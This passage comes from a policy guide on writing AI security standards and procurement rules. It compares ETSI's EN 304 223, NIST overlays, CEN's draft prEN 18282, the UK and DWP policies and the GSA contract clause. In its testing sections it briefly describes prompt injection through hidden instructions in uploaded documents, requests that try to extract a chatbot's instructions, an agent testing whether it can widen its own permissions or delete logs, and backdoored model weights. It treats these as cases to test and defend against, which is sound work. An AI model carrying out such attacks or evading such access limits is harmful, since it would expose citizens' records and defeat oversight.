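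The examples are also uneven in quality. Of the four on tailoring training to people's jobs, three only refer the reader back to the first. The guide doesn't always reproduce the code correctly either. Its wording on updating training includes "where necessary", which isn't in the final provision. An organisation that worked only from the guide could think it had more discretion than it does. Producing both documents from one master copy of the provisions would prevent such mismatches.

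Sotiropoulos left out how to check whether an organisation has met each provision, because standards bodies usually write a separate document for that.

### From a British code to a European Standard

DSIT took the code to ETSI because companies have a large role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. DSIT had hoped to do so in September 2024, but didn't publish the finished code until the end of January 2025. By April, ETSI had published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

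A technical specification needs only the approval of ETSI's own committee, but a European Standard also needs the approval of Europe's national standards organisations, which must then adopt it as a national standard. The approval process for the European Standard EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's standards body, EVS, had its edition in force by 31 December 2025.

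Adoption gives the text more authority. A buyer in Tallinn can now write a contract that cites an Estonian standard instead of a voluntary British code. But the standard, like any technical standard, isn't binding by itself.

The European Standard has the same 13 principles and 72 provisions as the code, almost word for word, so neither ETSI's committee nor the vote can have changed much of substance. The clearest change between April and December was in the references. The specification listed 21 documents as "normative", meaning readers need them to apply it. They included publications by Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia, so strictly speaking, a small company would have needed its competitors' white papers to comply. The European Standard made all of these optional.

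ETSI also explains how the roles relate to EU law, which the British code doesn't do. For example, developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act, and system operators can be "deployers".

Several errors remained in the text after the vote. The definition of end users still refers to "the voluntary Code". "Affected entities" are defined as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, where the drafters presumably meant indirectly affected. The text refers readers who want to know how to secure their data to the clause on supply chains, but the rules on keeping training data in separate environments are in the clause before it. Another cross-reference is to provisions on open source in a clause that has none. These errors will harm few organisations, but a drafter shouldn't assume that a vote by national bodies means someone has checked every line.

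### How NIST consults

DSIT asked for comments on a complete draft, whereas NIST asks for them before it has written any controls. In August 2025, NIST published a short concept paper on its AI overlays and opened a channel on the messaging service Slack that anyone could join. It also discussed the work in workshops. In January 2026, it published the outline for predictive AI, with questions for reviewers.

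Commenting early lets people influence decisions that are hard to reverse later. For example, NIST's reviewers can still challenge its assumption about the moderate baseline. In the UK, DSIT had already written the code's 12 principles when respondents who disliked its structure commented.

The NIST method is slow, though. Fourteen months after the concept paper, NIST still had only the one outline, while the British text went from public draft to European Standard in 19 months. The comparison is a little unfair because overlays are more detailed, but an agency that needs rules for AI agents this year can't wait for the overlays.

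A chat channel is also a poor record. Readers can learn from DSIT's response that restoring a clean system is only a recommendation because respondents asked for the change. Finding a reason like that in a year of messages would be much harder. The people who follow such a channel for a year are also likely to be those whose employers pay them to. An agency could combine the two methods by circulating an outline early, when changes are easy to make, and then holding a formal consultation on the full draft with a written response.

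### The influence of large suppliers

Large AI companies see more attacks on their models than almost anyone else, so a drafter who ignores them will write worse controls. They also have the most to gain from weak controls. It is impossible to tell how much influence they had in the UK consultation, because DSIT promised to keep responses confidential and let people reply anonymously. The government response describes what respondents wanted but not which kinds of organisation wanted it.

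The changes don't all favour suppliers. Dropping the six-month limit and the mention of red teaming made compliance easier, but developers also gained new duties, such as releasing hashes and giving operators the information they need to guide users. This is only weak evidence that suppliers didn't control the result, because large suppliers may already have been doing these things.

*In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that national votes can help some groups dominate, though they are meant to prevent this. It warns that giving national bodies more responsibility turns one European discussion into 30. A multinational can afford to take part in many of them, but a small company can't. This is a good argument about who gets to shape the text, but it matters less when national bodies are only approving a nearly finished text, as they were with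 EN 304 223.

Price affects openness too. Anyone can download ETSI's standards for free, but DIN, Germany's standards body, sells a different draft on AI security, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), from €149.80. The process behind that draft and others like it has also drawn official criticism. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how standards bodies develop AI standards for EU law.

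A government that runs its own consultation can do better with little extra work. It can publish each organisation's reply under its name unless the organisation gives a good reason for secrecy, and note beside each change whether suppliers, buyers or independent researchers asked for it.

### The separate standard for the EU AI Act

A company that meets EN 304 223 cannot assume that it meets the EU AI Act. Under the Act, authorities presume that anyone who follows a "harmonised" standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A standard qualifies for this presumption only if the European Commission requested it and then published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

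EN 304 223 doesn't appear to have started with a Commission request. ETSI has separate approval procedures for standards its members propose and standards the Commission requests, and this one went through the members' procedure. EVS also lists no EU directive or regulation for it. A supplier can still show a regulator its work under EN 304 223 as evidence of good security, but the regulator doesn't have to accept it.

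Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standard intended for the Act. Their draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), supports Article 15(5) on the cyber security of high-risk AI systems. It leaves ordinary IT security to other standards.

The draft is more than three times as long as EN 304 223 and is structured differently, with most measures grouped by attack, such as data poisoning or theft of confidential information. For each group, CEN and CENELEC specify ways to prevent the attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it and "control" it. Drafters should be careful with the word "control", which here means a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. This is much narrower than NIST's meaning. SP 800-53 always treats least privilege as a control, but the European draft would put a measure that only keeps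 attackers out under "prevent".

The draft gives generative AI much less space. Its clause on threats to generative models takes up about one page and has no subdivisions, while data poisoning gets about two pages in five parts. The draft may therefore help a buyer of chatbots or agents less than a bank that scores loans. It lets providers use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as they justify this in their technical documentation.

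CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members for comment in May 2026, and the German consultation closed on 15 July. They do not appear to have published a final version by early December. They may be able to publish it without a formal vote, under an exceptional measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025 to speed up standards for the Act. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, there is no formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with mistakes that people had already reported. CEN and CENELEC don't seem to use the measure every time, since the record for a related standard, CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), shows a formal vote that closed in June.

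The pressure has eased a little because the EU has postponed the rules these standards support. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main duties for one large group of high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and that others have until August 2028. European Parliament Research (*AI Act*, 2025) also expects the amended Act to take full effect in 2028.

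An agency writing a standard in the meantime can cite EN 304 223, which is stable and free. It shouldn't cite prEN 18282 as a requirement yet, because the wording may change and CEN and CENELEC forbid referring to the draft as a European Standard. If its suppliers sell high-risk systems in the EU, the agency can keep a table that matches its controls to the draft's clauses, and publish the table once the final text is out.

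## Deciding who checks and what counts as a pass

An agency that cites EN 304 223 in a contract still has to decide who will check the supplier's work and what result is good enough. ETSI requires developers to ensure that every system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. System operators must then test it before deployment, with the developers' help. ETSI only recommends, in the same wording as the UK government's code, that operators and developers use independent security testers "with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". A company can therefore leave all the testing to the programmers who built the system and still comply.

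ETSI doesn't set a pass mark either. A developer who tested a chatbot, found that it leaked people's addresses and released it anyway would meet the provisions on testing, though probably not those on managing risk. ETSI planned a separate specification, TS 104 216, on assessing whether organisations conform to the standard. In January 2026 the news service Wired-Gov described it as still in development, so drafters should check whether it is out before writing their own.

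### Developers, specialists and outsiders

Suppose a housing department is building a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing benefit. Tenants log in, and the chatbot can look up the date and amount of their next payment.

Developers are the cheapest people to check the system because they know the code and can rerun a test on every new version at almost no cost. Sotiropoulos suggests automating tests against common attacks on language models. Such tests are good at catching old faults that return, such as one tenant being able to see another's payments after an update. They rarely catch anything the developers didn't think of. If the team believes that tenants will only type questions, nobody will test what happens when a tenant uploads a letter containing hidden instructions. The developers also decide whether an odd result is a fault or a fluke while they have a launch date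 to meet.

A security specialist who joins the team early can catch mistakes before anyone builds them, for example by asking why the chatbot's account can read every tenant's whole file when it needs only two fields from one tenant's file. For a chatbot that connects to other systems, Sotiropoulos suggests listing each connection and its permissions, then asking a specialist what harm they could do with that access. This review might take an afternoon, while redesigning the account after launch could take months.

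Security specialists are scarce. One who covers ten projects can give each only half a day a week, and may know a lot about networks but little about language models. After a few months, the specialist is also judging a design they helped produce. Unless the specialist has the power to delay a release, the project manager can launch against their advice.

Independent assessors haven't absorbed the team's assumptions and don't share its deadline, so they are the most likely to try uploading the letter, and tenants have more reason to believe their report. They also take the most money and time, since the department has to pay their fee, prepare evidence and often wait until they are available. They usually see the system briefly, near the end, when changing its design is expensive, and their findings apply only to the version they tested. If the supplier chooses and pays them, they have a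 reason to be lenient.

Assessors can also check the wrong things. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has been removing guidance it had added to NIST's controls. It concluded that this guidance led providers and assessors to focus on older, government-specific methods, which in some cases made modern services less secure.

A department needs developers, specialists and independent assessors to check any system that handles personal data or can change records. For a tool that only helps staff reword their own letters, automated tests and a few hours of a specialist's time are usually enough. Drafters should set this threshold in the standard, because a project team short of money will tend to decide that its own system is harmless.

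### How the UK divides the work

British central government relies mainly on project teams to assess themselves. Under the UK government's *Secure by Design Policy*, departments and their agencies must test security controls before deployment and regularly afterwards. They must reassess the controls when the service or the threats change, and regularly provide the people accountable for the risk with evidence that the controls work. The policy doesn't specify who should do the testing. To show that it complies, a project has to achieve a "high" confidence profile in a self-assessment tracker.

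According to the Government Digital Service's *Questions about Secure by Design*, the project team records in the tracker which of the recommended activities it has carried out, and a formula turns the answers into a low, medium or high score. The team keeps the tracker up to date with help from its security lead, and the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project, is supposed to make sure it does. Security specialists may both advise on the design and help fill in the tracker, so they can end up assessing their own advice.

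A project gets an outside check when it asks for approval to spend money. The team states on the form whether it has completed the tracker and scored "high", and a central team in the Government Digital Service assesses whether the project follows the principles. A project that doesn't follow them may wait longer for its next round of funding. But the Government Digital Service wants to encourage organisations to improve, "not to halt those that need to make improvements". A department that falls short can record the shortfall as a risk, take steps to reduce it and work towards complying later.

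This is a reasonable way to get hundreds of projects to think about security early, and it costs little. But a "high" score shows only that a team reports having done the right activities, not that a determined tester tried to break into the chatbot and failed. The Government Digital Service warns that the score "does not replace the need for security assurance practices". Anyone copying the arrangement should include the warning, because a busy manager will see "high" and assume that the system is safe.

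The policy also has a gap that matters more for AI than for most software. It covers new services and significant changes to existing ones, but not services in operation or routine maintenance. If the supplier replaces the housing chatbot's model four months after launch, the department decides for itself whether that is maintenance or a significant change. It could reasonably call the change significant, since the policy gives a big change in cyber risk as an example, but it could also call it maintenance. A separate scheme, GovAssure, assesses whole organisations and live services that are part of critical national infrastructure, which the chatbot probably isn't. A drafter can close the gap by adding a sentence that says any change of model is a significant change.

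The Government AI Security Team, which the Government Security Group described as new in July 2025, can help departments that lack a specialist. The group says the team gives advice, investigates technical solutions and provides a view of AI security risks across government. The team's published role doesn't include approving or blocking systems, so consulting it doesn't count as passing a check.

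*Secure by Design* (2026), a post on the official Data in government blog, describes how the Government Digital Service automated its "assurance" reporting. Hundreds of organisations now fill in online forms about their progress in adopting Secure by Design. Software extracts, validates and stores the answers for analysis, work that used to take analysts weeks of sorting through spreadsheets. Each department then gets a summary comparing its progress with others'.

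The central team can now see quickly which organisations are falling behind, but the data are those organisations' own accounts of their progress. Software can reject a form with a missing date, but it can't detect from the form whether a chatbot leaks payment details. The government says it is exploring wider uses for the system. It would be useful to collect the results of automated tests, such as a nightly attempt by a dummy tenant to open someone else's record.

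### Rules on independence

American rules go further in requiring outsiders. NIST's control CA-2(1) requires organisations to use independent assessors. According to the copy in grokify's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, they must be free of any real or apparent conflict of interest over how the organisation develops, runs or manages the system. In a related control on monitoring, NIST adds that they don't assess their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they are serving, or advocate for whoever hired them. A specialist who helped design the housing chatbot could not assess it under these rules.

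CA-2(1), the control on independent assessors, is in the moderate baseline. Penetration testing, in which skilled people try to break into a system, is required only in the high baseline, as is an independent team to do it. An agency can therefore have a moderate-impact chatbot independently assessed without anyone attacking it. Drafters should add CA-8(1), the control on independent penetration testing, for AI systems that read text from strangers, whatever the baseline.

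FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires cloud providers in three of FedRAMP's four certification classes to have an independent assessment at least once a year. The rules become compulsory in stages up to January 2027. Assessors have to confirm that the provider has put each security measure in place as documented and that it works. If the provider's documents mention a firewall, the assessor has to confirm that the firewall's rules exist and that it is blocking traffic. FedRAMP tells assessors to look at the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and adds "don't simply review documentation or screenshots".

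The same rules deal with two common ways assessors lose their independence. Providers include the assessor's findings in the file that agencies read, so assessors must check that nobody has changed what the findings mean. Assessors may also advise the provider on improvements unless doing so is likely to compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP is right not to ban advice, because whoever finds a weakness often knows how to fix it. But the word "likely" leaves a lot to the judgement of assessors, who want the provider to hire them again. A drafter could add that whoever designs a fix must not test it.

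The Australian Signals Directorate keeps a register of individuals it has endorsed to assess systems and cloud services against its Information Security Manual, through the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). This helps departments that wouldn't know how to judge an assessor's competence. However, a register's usefulness depends on the skills it requires, and someone who knows the manual thoroughly may never have attempted a prompt injection. A country that already has a register could add an AI qualification to it.

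In Australia, an assessor reports on a system's controls and remaining risks, and an official decides whether the system may operate. NIST divides the work in the same way and requires the authorising official to be a federal employee, because that person is accountable for the risk of running the system. This separation lets assessors report problems without having to cancel a project, and it prevents officials from blaming a contractor for risks the officials themselves accepted.

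### How to write an assessment procedure

Two competent assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same control if nobody has written down how to check it. SP 800-53A, the companion volume to NIST's control catalogue, gives procedures for checking every control. NIST (2022) updated it to match the current controls. An earlier edition uses a control on backups to explain the method, which a drafter can follow in three steps.

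1. *Split the control into statements that are either true or false.* NIST calls these determination statements. The control requires an organisation to back up users' information at a frequency that it sets for itself. This becomes two statements. One is that the organisation has set a frequency consistent with its plans for recovering from a failure, and the other is that it makes backups that often.
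2. *Choose how to find out.* Assessors can examine documents, settings and records, interview staff, or test the system by using it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.
3. *Set the effort.* Depth is how rigorously the assessor looks, and coverage is how much they look at. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive.

The first step also reduces the harm that can come from letting organisations fill in blanks. An organisation that filled in "every five years" for its backups would back up on schedule but fail the statement about recovery plans.

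Drafters often forget the third step. In its 2024 procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information, NIST lets the customer define the assessment's depth and coverage. If neither the standard nor the customer defines them, the organisation paying for the assessment may choose "basic" for both.

NIST breaks every control into statements with yes-or-no answers, but someone still has to judge how much each failure matters. When NIST published its draft of the current edition, it warned that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork." It wanted them to guide decisions about risk. For example, an overdue review and an agent that can open every citizen's file are both failures, and someone has to decide which of them should stop a release.

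### A procedure for an agent's access

The Ministry of Fisheries has a rule that while its agent is working on a licence application, the agent's account must have access only to that applicant's record. This applies NIST's least-privilege control, AC-6, to an agent. The ministry could check it with this procedure:

| Statement to decide | Examine or ask | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The office has listed what the agent needs for each kind of task | Read the list, then ask a licensing officer what the agent does on a normal day | None |
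| The agent's permissions match the list | Ask the administrator which exceptions they have granted this year | Export the settings from the licensing system and compare them with the list |
| Access stays within the current application | Read the log of refused attempts | During one application, use the agent's account to try to open and change other boats' records through every tool |
| Access ends with the task | Read the rule that closes access | Finish the application and try to open the same record again |
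| The agent can do no more than the officer it is working for | Compare the two sets of permissions | Start a task as a junior officer and try an action reserved for senior staff |
| The agent cannot widen its own access | Ask who can change permissions | Use the agent's account to try to change a permission and delete a log entry |

The statement about the officer comes from AC-6(8), which stops chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. NIST leaves blank which software the control covers. FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills the blank with all software except what is explicitly documented. This is a good value for agents too, because the organisation has to write down each exception.

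The tester can learn things from the interviews that the settings don't show. For example, the administrator may mention that in March they got tired of approving exceptions for boat sales and gave the agent access to everything on Fridays. The tester should include a sale in the test and check that the agent can reach only the buyer's and seller's records.

The ministry should run the tests on a copy of the licensing system with invented boats. NIST warns that assessments can disrupt live systems, and a successful test of this control on the live system would change a real person's licence. The copy needs the same permissions as the original, or the result won't show how the original would behave.

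To pass, the agent must meet all six statements. One successful attempt to open or change another boat's record is a failure, no matter how many attempts the system refused. This is fair because ordinary software enforces the permissions and should give the same answer every time.

It is also worth hiding an instruction in an application to see whether the agent obeys it, but this tests only one wording on one occasion. The tests with the agent's account assess permissions for every state the model could be in, including unexpected ones, as Sotiropoulos advises organisations to do.

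### What a pass mark measures

Some requirements depend on how the model responds. The housing department wants its chatbot to refuse hostile requests, such as those to reveal its instructions or help forge a tenancy agreement. No chatbot refuses all of them, so the department needs a pass mark. It chooses 95%, the figure China's standards committee set for refusals, and tests the chatbot with 100 requests.

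Suppose the chatbot would refuse 93% of such requests over an endless supply of them. It isn't good enough and should fail. But it will pass if it happens to make five mistakes or fewer on these 100. If each request has a 7% chance of causing a mistake, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* mistakes is

P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.07^*k* × 0.93^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* requests go wrong. For five mistakes, C(100, 5) is 75,287,520, and the formula gives 12.8%. The chances of four, three, two, one and no mistakes are 8.9%, 4.9%, 2.0%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Together they come to about 29%, so an inadequate chatbot has better than a one-in-four chance of passing.

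With 500 requests, the chatbot passes if it makes 25 mistakes or fewer, but it will make 35 on average. The same calculation gives it a 4.3% chance of passing. The table compares it with a good chatbot, which would refuse 97% of requests in the long run.

| Test | Chance that the 93% chatbot passes | Chance that the 97% chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, at least 95 refused | 29% | 92% |
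| 300 requests, at least 285 refused | 10% | 98% |
| 500 requests, at least 475 refused | 4% | 99.5% |
| 100 requests, at least 98 refused | 3% | 42% |

In the last row, the department keeps the short test and raises the pass mark. The bad chatbot almost always fails, but the good one also fails more than half the time. A longer test separates them much better, though it takes more work because someone has to judge each answer. At two minutes an answer, judging the answers to 500 requests would take about 17 hours, which is a small amount of work for a chatbot that thousands of tenants will use.

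The standard should also limit retakes. If the supplier can take three fresh tests of 100 requests and submit the best score, the 93% chatbot's chance of passing rises from 29% to 64%. The simplest rule is to count every attempt and require the supplier to report them all.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, and test writers often break this assumption without noticing. Suppose they think of ten attacks and write ten versions of each. If the chatbot treats every version of an attack alike, the department has in effect run only ten tests. Failing one attack means failing ten requests, so the chatbot passes only if it resists all ten attacks. The chance of that is 0.93 to the power of 10, or 48%. A standard should therefore specify how many different kinds of attack a test must include, as well as how many requests.

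Attackers can still succeed after an honest pass. Someone who makes 14 separate attempts against a chatbot that refuses 95% of them has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The pass mark is useful for comparing suppliers or noticing that an update has made the chatbot worse, but it can't protect the payment records, which need limits like those on the fisheries agent.

### Why test questions wear out

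A fixed set of test requests becomes less useful once developers have seen it, because they can train the chatbot on those requests or add a filter that recognises them. Suppose the supplier has seen half of the 100 requests and blocks them all. The 93% chatbot can then make up to five mistakes on the other 50, and its chance of passing rises from 29% to 86%, although it is no better at refusing new requests.

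This can happen without cheating. Assessors report which requests got through, the developers fix those, and everyone runs the same test again. The score improves whether or not the developers have fixed the underlying weakness. Test questions published online may also end up in the next model's training data.

Assessors should keep a large private bank of test requests and draw a random sample for each test. They should then show developers the requests that succeeded, rather than keep every request secret, because developers can't fix a fault they haven't been shown. EN 304 223 recommends sharing test findings between developers and operators. Once shared, those requests should be retired. Assessors should also write some new requests after the developers have finished work, so that nobody could have prepared for them.

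Changing the questions makes scores hard to compare from one year to the next. A drop from 97% to 94% could mean the chatbot got worse or the new questions are harder. Assessors can find out which by also running the old version of the chatbot on the new questions.

### Who does what for one release

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) points out that AI systems keep changing, so there is no "final version" to check. Responsibilities therefore have to cover what happens after a release as well as before it. For the housing chatbot, the department could divide them like this:

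| When | Task | Who is responsible | What counts as done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | List what the chatbot can reach and the harm it could do | Security specialist, with the developers | The director of housing benefit has agreed the list |
| Every new version | Run automated tests of access and known attacks | Developers | The system refuses every forbidden attempt to open a record, and the chatbot resists at least as many attacks as the last version |
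| Before release | Attack the chatbot and test its account | Independent testers, whom the head of security chooses | No tester can open another tenant's record, and the chatbot refuses at least 475 of 500 new hostile requests |
| Before release | Accept the remaining risk or refuse to | Director of housing benefit | A signed decision that lists every unresolved finding |
| After release | Watch the logs and look out for changes that require a recheck | Service manager | A monthly report to the director |
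| At any time | Switch the chatbot off | Duty operations officer or head of security | Tenants see the helpline number instead |
| After a stoppage | Switch it back on | Director of housing benefit | The testers have confirmed the fix |

The head of security chooses the testers because the project manager would be tempted to pick the quickest. The director accepts the risk because a leak would harm the director's tenants. The Secure by Design policy requires a senior official to be accountable for a service's security risks while a team is delivering it. Somebody still has to be accountable after the project team has left, so the table names the same director throughout.

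Stopping the chatbot is deliberately easier than restarting it. The duty officer can stop it at any hour without permission and shouldn't be criticised for a false alarm, since tenants can ring the helpline while it is off. Restarting it requires approval from the director, who is accountable for the decision.

The department also has to decide what triggers a recheck:

- *The supplier changes the model.* The independent testers repeat the full test, even if the supplier describes the change as minor.
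- *The chatbot gets a new tool or source of data.* The specialist updates the list of possible harms, and the independent testers check access again.
- *Someone edits the chatbot's standing instructions.* The developers rerun the automated tests before the edit goes live.
- *A new kind of attack appears, or the chatbot has a security incident.* The specialist decides within a week which tests to repeat.
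- *A year passes without any of these.* The independent testers repeat the full test anyway.

A change of model is the most important reason to reassess a system and the easiest to miss. The UK toolkit gives an update to the underlying model as an example of when to reassess the risks. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but the supplier decides what is major and may consider only its typical customers. The department can't rely on the supplier to announce every change, so the service manager should put the same 50 private questions to the chatbot each week. If the answers change suddenly, the manager has a reason to ring the supplier.

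ETSI also recommends that developers help operators evaluate changes, for example by giving them early access to a new model. With a month's access, the testers can finish before the switch. If the supplier withdraws the old model before the testers have finished, the chatbot stays off and tenants use the helpline.

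## Applying the standard to suppliers and handling exceptions

The housing department can choose its testers and switch its chatbot off, but it has little control over the model. The supplier holds the weights, knows what went into the training data and decides when to replace the model with a new version. Sometimes the supplier also lacks this access and control, because it rents the model from another company and adds only the user interface and the link to the payment records.

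Most public bodies can meet a rule about training data or model weights only with the supplier's help, and the supplier has no duty to provide it unless a contract requires it to.

### Sorting the controls

A drafter can start by asking who is able to carry out each control. For the housing chatbot, the answer might look like this:

| Who acts | Controls | Evidence that they work |
|---|---|---|
| The department | Limit what the chatbot's account can read, decide who may edit its standing instructions, switch it off | The department's own tests |
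| The supplier | Record where the training data came from, protect the weights, keep one customer's data away from another's | An independent test report, records open to inspection or, failing those, a signed statement |
| Both | Keep logs, test new versions, deal with incidents | Separate evidence from each side for its own part |

Controls shared between the supplier and the department need the most careful wording. Suppose the chatbot can log every document it reads, but only if the department turns logging on. The supplier says its product has logging, the department assumes logs are being kept, and after an attack there are no logs to review. The standard should split this into two controls, one requiring the supplier to provide logging and explain how to turn it on, and one requiring the department to turn it on and review the logs every week.

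The drafter should also say what evidence the department will accept for each of the supplier's controls. A signed statement takes the supplier almost no effort, so it should be enough only where a false one would do little harm.

### The DWP's policy for staff and suppliers

The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, last updated on 9 April 2026, has separate rules for staff and suppliers. The department (DWP) pays benefits and state pensions, so it holds sensitive information about millions of people.

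DWP staff may use approved AI tools, and any online AI tools they can open on a work device, when their work requires it. They need approval from a governance board before they give a tool personal data, unpublished DWP code or information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. They also need approval to significantly change how they use an approved tool. They must check the tool's output for errors and bias "to the best of their ability", and declare that they used AI if someone asks, for example in a freedom of information request. If a tool processes personal data or its output will affect people, they must follow the data protection assessment process. Staff who fail to report a security incident can lose their jobs.

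The policy bans one product by name, the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, which staff must not try to open on DWP devices. The department can easily enforce this by blocking the website and looking for attempts to reach it. But the policy gives no reason for the ban, so readers can't tell whether a similar service would be acceptable. It also doesn't specify whether staff may use other companies' products that are built on DeepSeek's published model weights. The supplier rules don't repeat the ban.

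Those rules, in Annex A, cover companies that handle DWP information, provide its hardware, run systems inside its networks or use AI in work for it. These suppliers need explicit approval to use the same three kinds of information. They must declare which AI tools they use, provide evidence of how they got the output, and tell DWP before they add AI to an existing service. This last rule is probably the most useful in the annex for a department whose supplier might otherwise add a chatbot to its payroll software without telling it. DWP says it will regularly assess compliance and may need to inspect systems and documents.

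Annex B lists the boards and teams that staff can approach. The Digital Design Authority leads on approving new digital tools and their uses, while the AI Delivery Board gives formal sign-off for introducing AI across the department. Other teams assess security risks, advise on data protection or manage transfers of data out of DWP. Staff could easily be unsure which of the two boards is the "relevant" one for a new use of an approved tool. A drafter who copies the annex should add a line for each common request, naming the one board that decides it.

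The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lets anyone who wants to break a rule in its security policy ask for an exception if there is a business case. A supplier that can't comply must talk to its contract manager, who must contact the Security Policy and Standards Team. The policy doesn't specify who makes the decision, what the supplier must do instead, how long an exception lasts or where the department records it. DWP may have internal procedures that cover these points, but a supplier reading the published policy wouldn't know what to put in its request.

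The policy governs how people use AI tools much more than how engineers build them. It should stop a caseworker from pasting a claimant's medical history into a website. It would be of little help to a team building an agent that reads claimants' letters, because it doesn't mention prompt injection, model testing or limits on an agent's permissions.

### The US contract clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use, has written requirements for AI suppliers into a standard clause. It circulated the first draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and two more in March and June. Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* reports that GSA announced the final version on 28 September and that it took effect on 19 October. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from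 its own regulations that applies immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow.

The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product that has one as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. The table gives the main security terms as described in Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) and the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

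| Subject | What the contractor must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | Give access to the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" only |
| Changes in behaviour | Report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers worse, within seven days | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
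| Testing | Help the government run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use | "Best efforts" only |
| Violations of the clause | Tell the contracting officer within 72 hours | Material violations only |
| Records of an agent's work | Supply a summary of its steps, its sources and which human reviewers had access | Covers only what the system records |
| End of the contract | Delete government data, including copies and any model fine-tuned for the government, and document the deletion | Unless the government directs otherwise in writing |

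The June draft also barred contractors from using government data to train models or for other commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news. The final clause overrides the contractor's terms of service where the two conflict. Otherwise, an official who clicks "I agree" on a chatbot's sign-up page might accept terms that the contract forbids.

When security depends on how the buyer sets up the product, the contractor must provide the guidance, documentation and technical means to set it up properly. This is a good model for shared controls. It would have required the supplier in the missing-logs case to explain how to turn logging on.

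The wording in the last column is weak partly because contractors don't control everything they sell. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor only has to tell its customers within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. In a real example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that took the full five business days to tell its customers would have left them 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day test only if the agency has its test questions ready and can access the new model immediately.

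Zava advises private buyers to check that each right works in practice before relying on it, and public buyers could do the same in a pilot. They can ask the supplier for a replacement model they can call, a test run on the live service, a sample deletion record and a trace from one agent. A supplier that can't produce a trace during the pilot, when it is trying to win the contract, is unlikely to produce one after an incident.

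### What changed after comment

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The final clause no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer says otherwise. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failures, the clause also caps the contractor's share of the cost of decommissioning a system at 25% of the value of the affected order. If an order is worth $400,000 and removing the system costs $150,000, the contractor pays at most $100,000 and the agency pays the rest.

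Not every change helped suppliers. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with performance problems. The government can now suspend a model at any time. The prime contractor must also use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, rather than the "due diligence" required in the draft.

The most important change for security affects companies further down the supply chain. In June, their duties depended on their role, such as developing the model. Under the final clause, the duties apply to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

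Applying the clause only to suppliers that handle government data makes sense for leaks, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it. It works less well for poisoning. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles government data, but any backdoor in the weights comes with the download. The contractor remains responsible to the government but may have no duties under the clause to pass on to the developer.

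GSA doesn't make contractors pass down its requirements on foreign control for downloaded models that are "fully open", meaning that anyone can inspect their code and training data. The exemption doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights, so developers have a small reason to disclose their training data.

Reactions were mostly warmer than they had been to the drafts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who called the text "a significant improvement". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" because GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". She also welcomed the protection for records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does. For instance, the hours when an embassy's staff use a chatbot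 could show that they are preparing for something.

The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, was still worried that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the public sector. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people will interpret differently. The same objection applies to vague security requirements.

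### Defence contracts

Congress has ordered the US Defense Department to set AI security requirements for its contractors, but they aren't in place yet. The order is in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, says the department must develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and weigh costs against benefits when tailoring the requirements. The framework covers both physical and cyber security.

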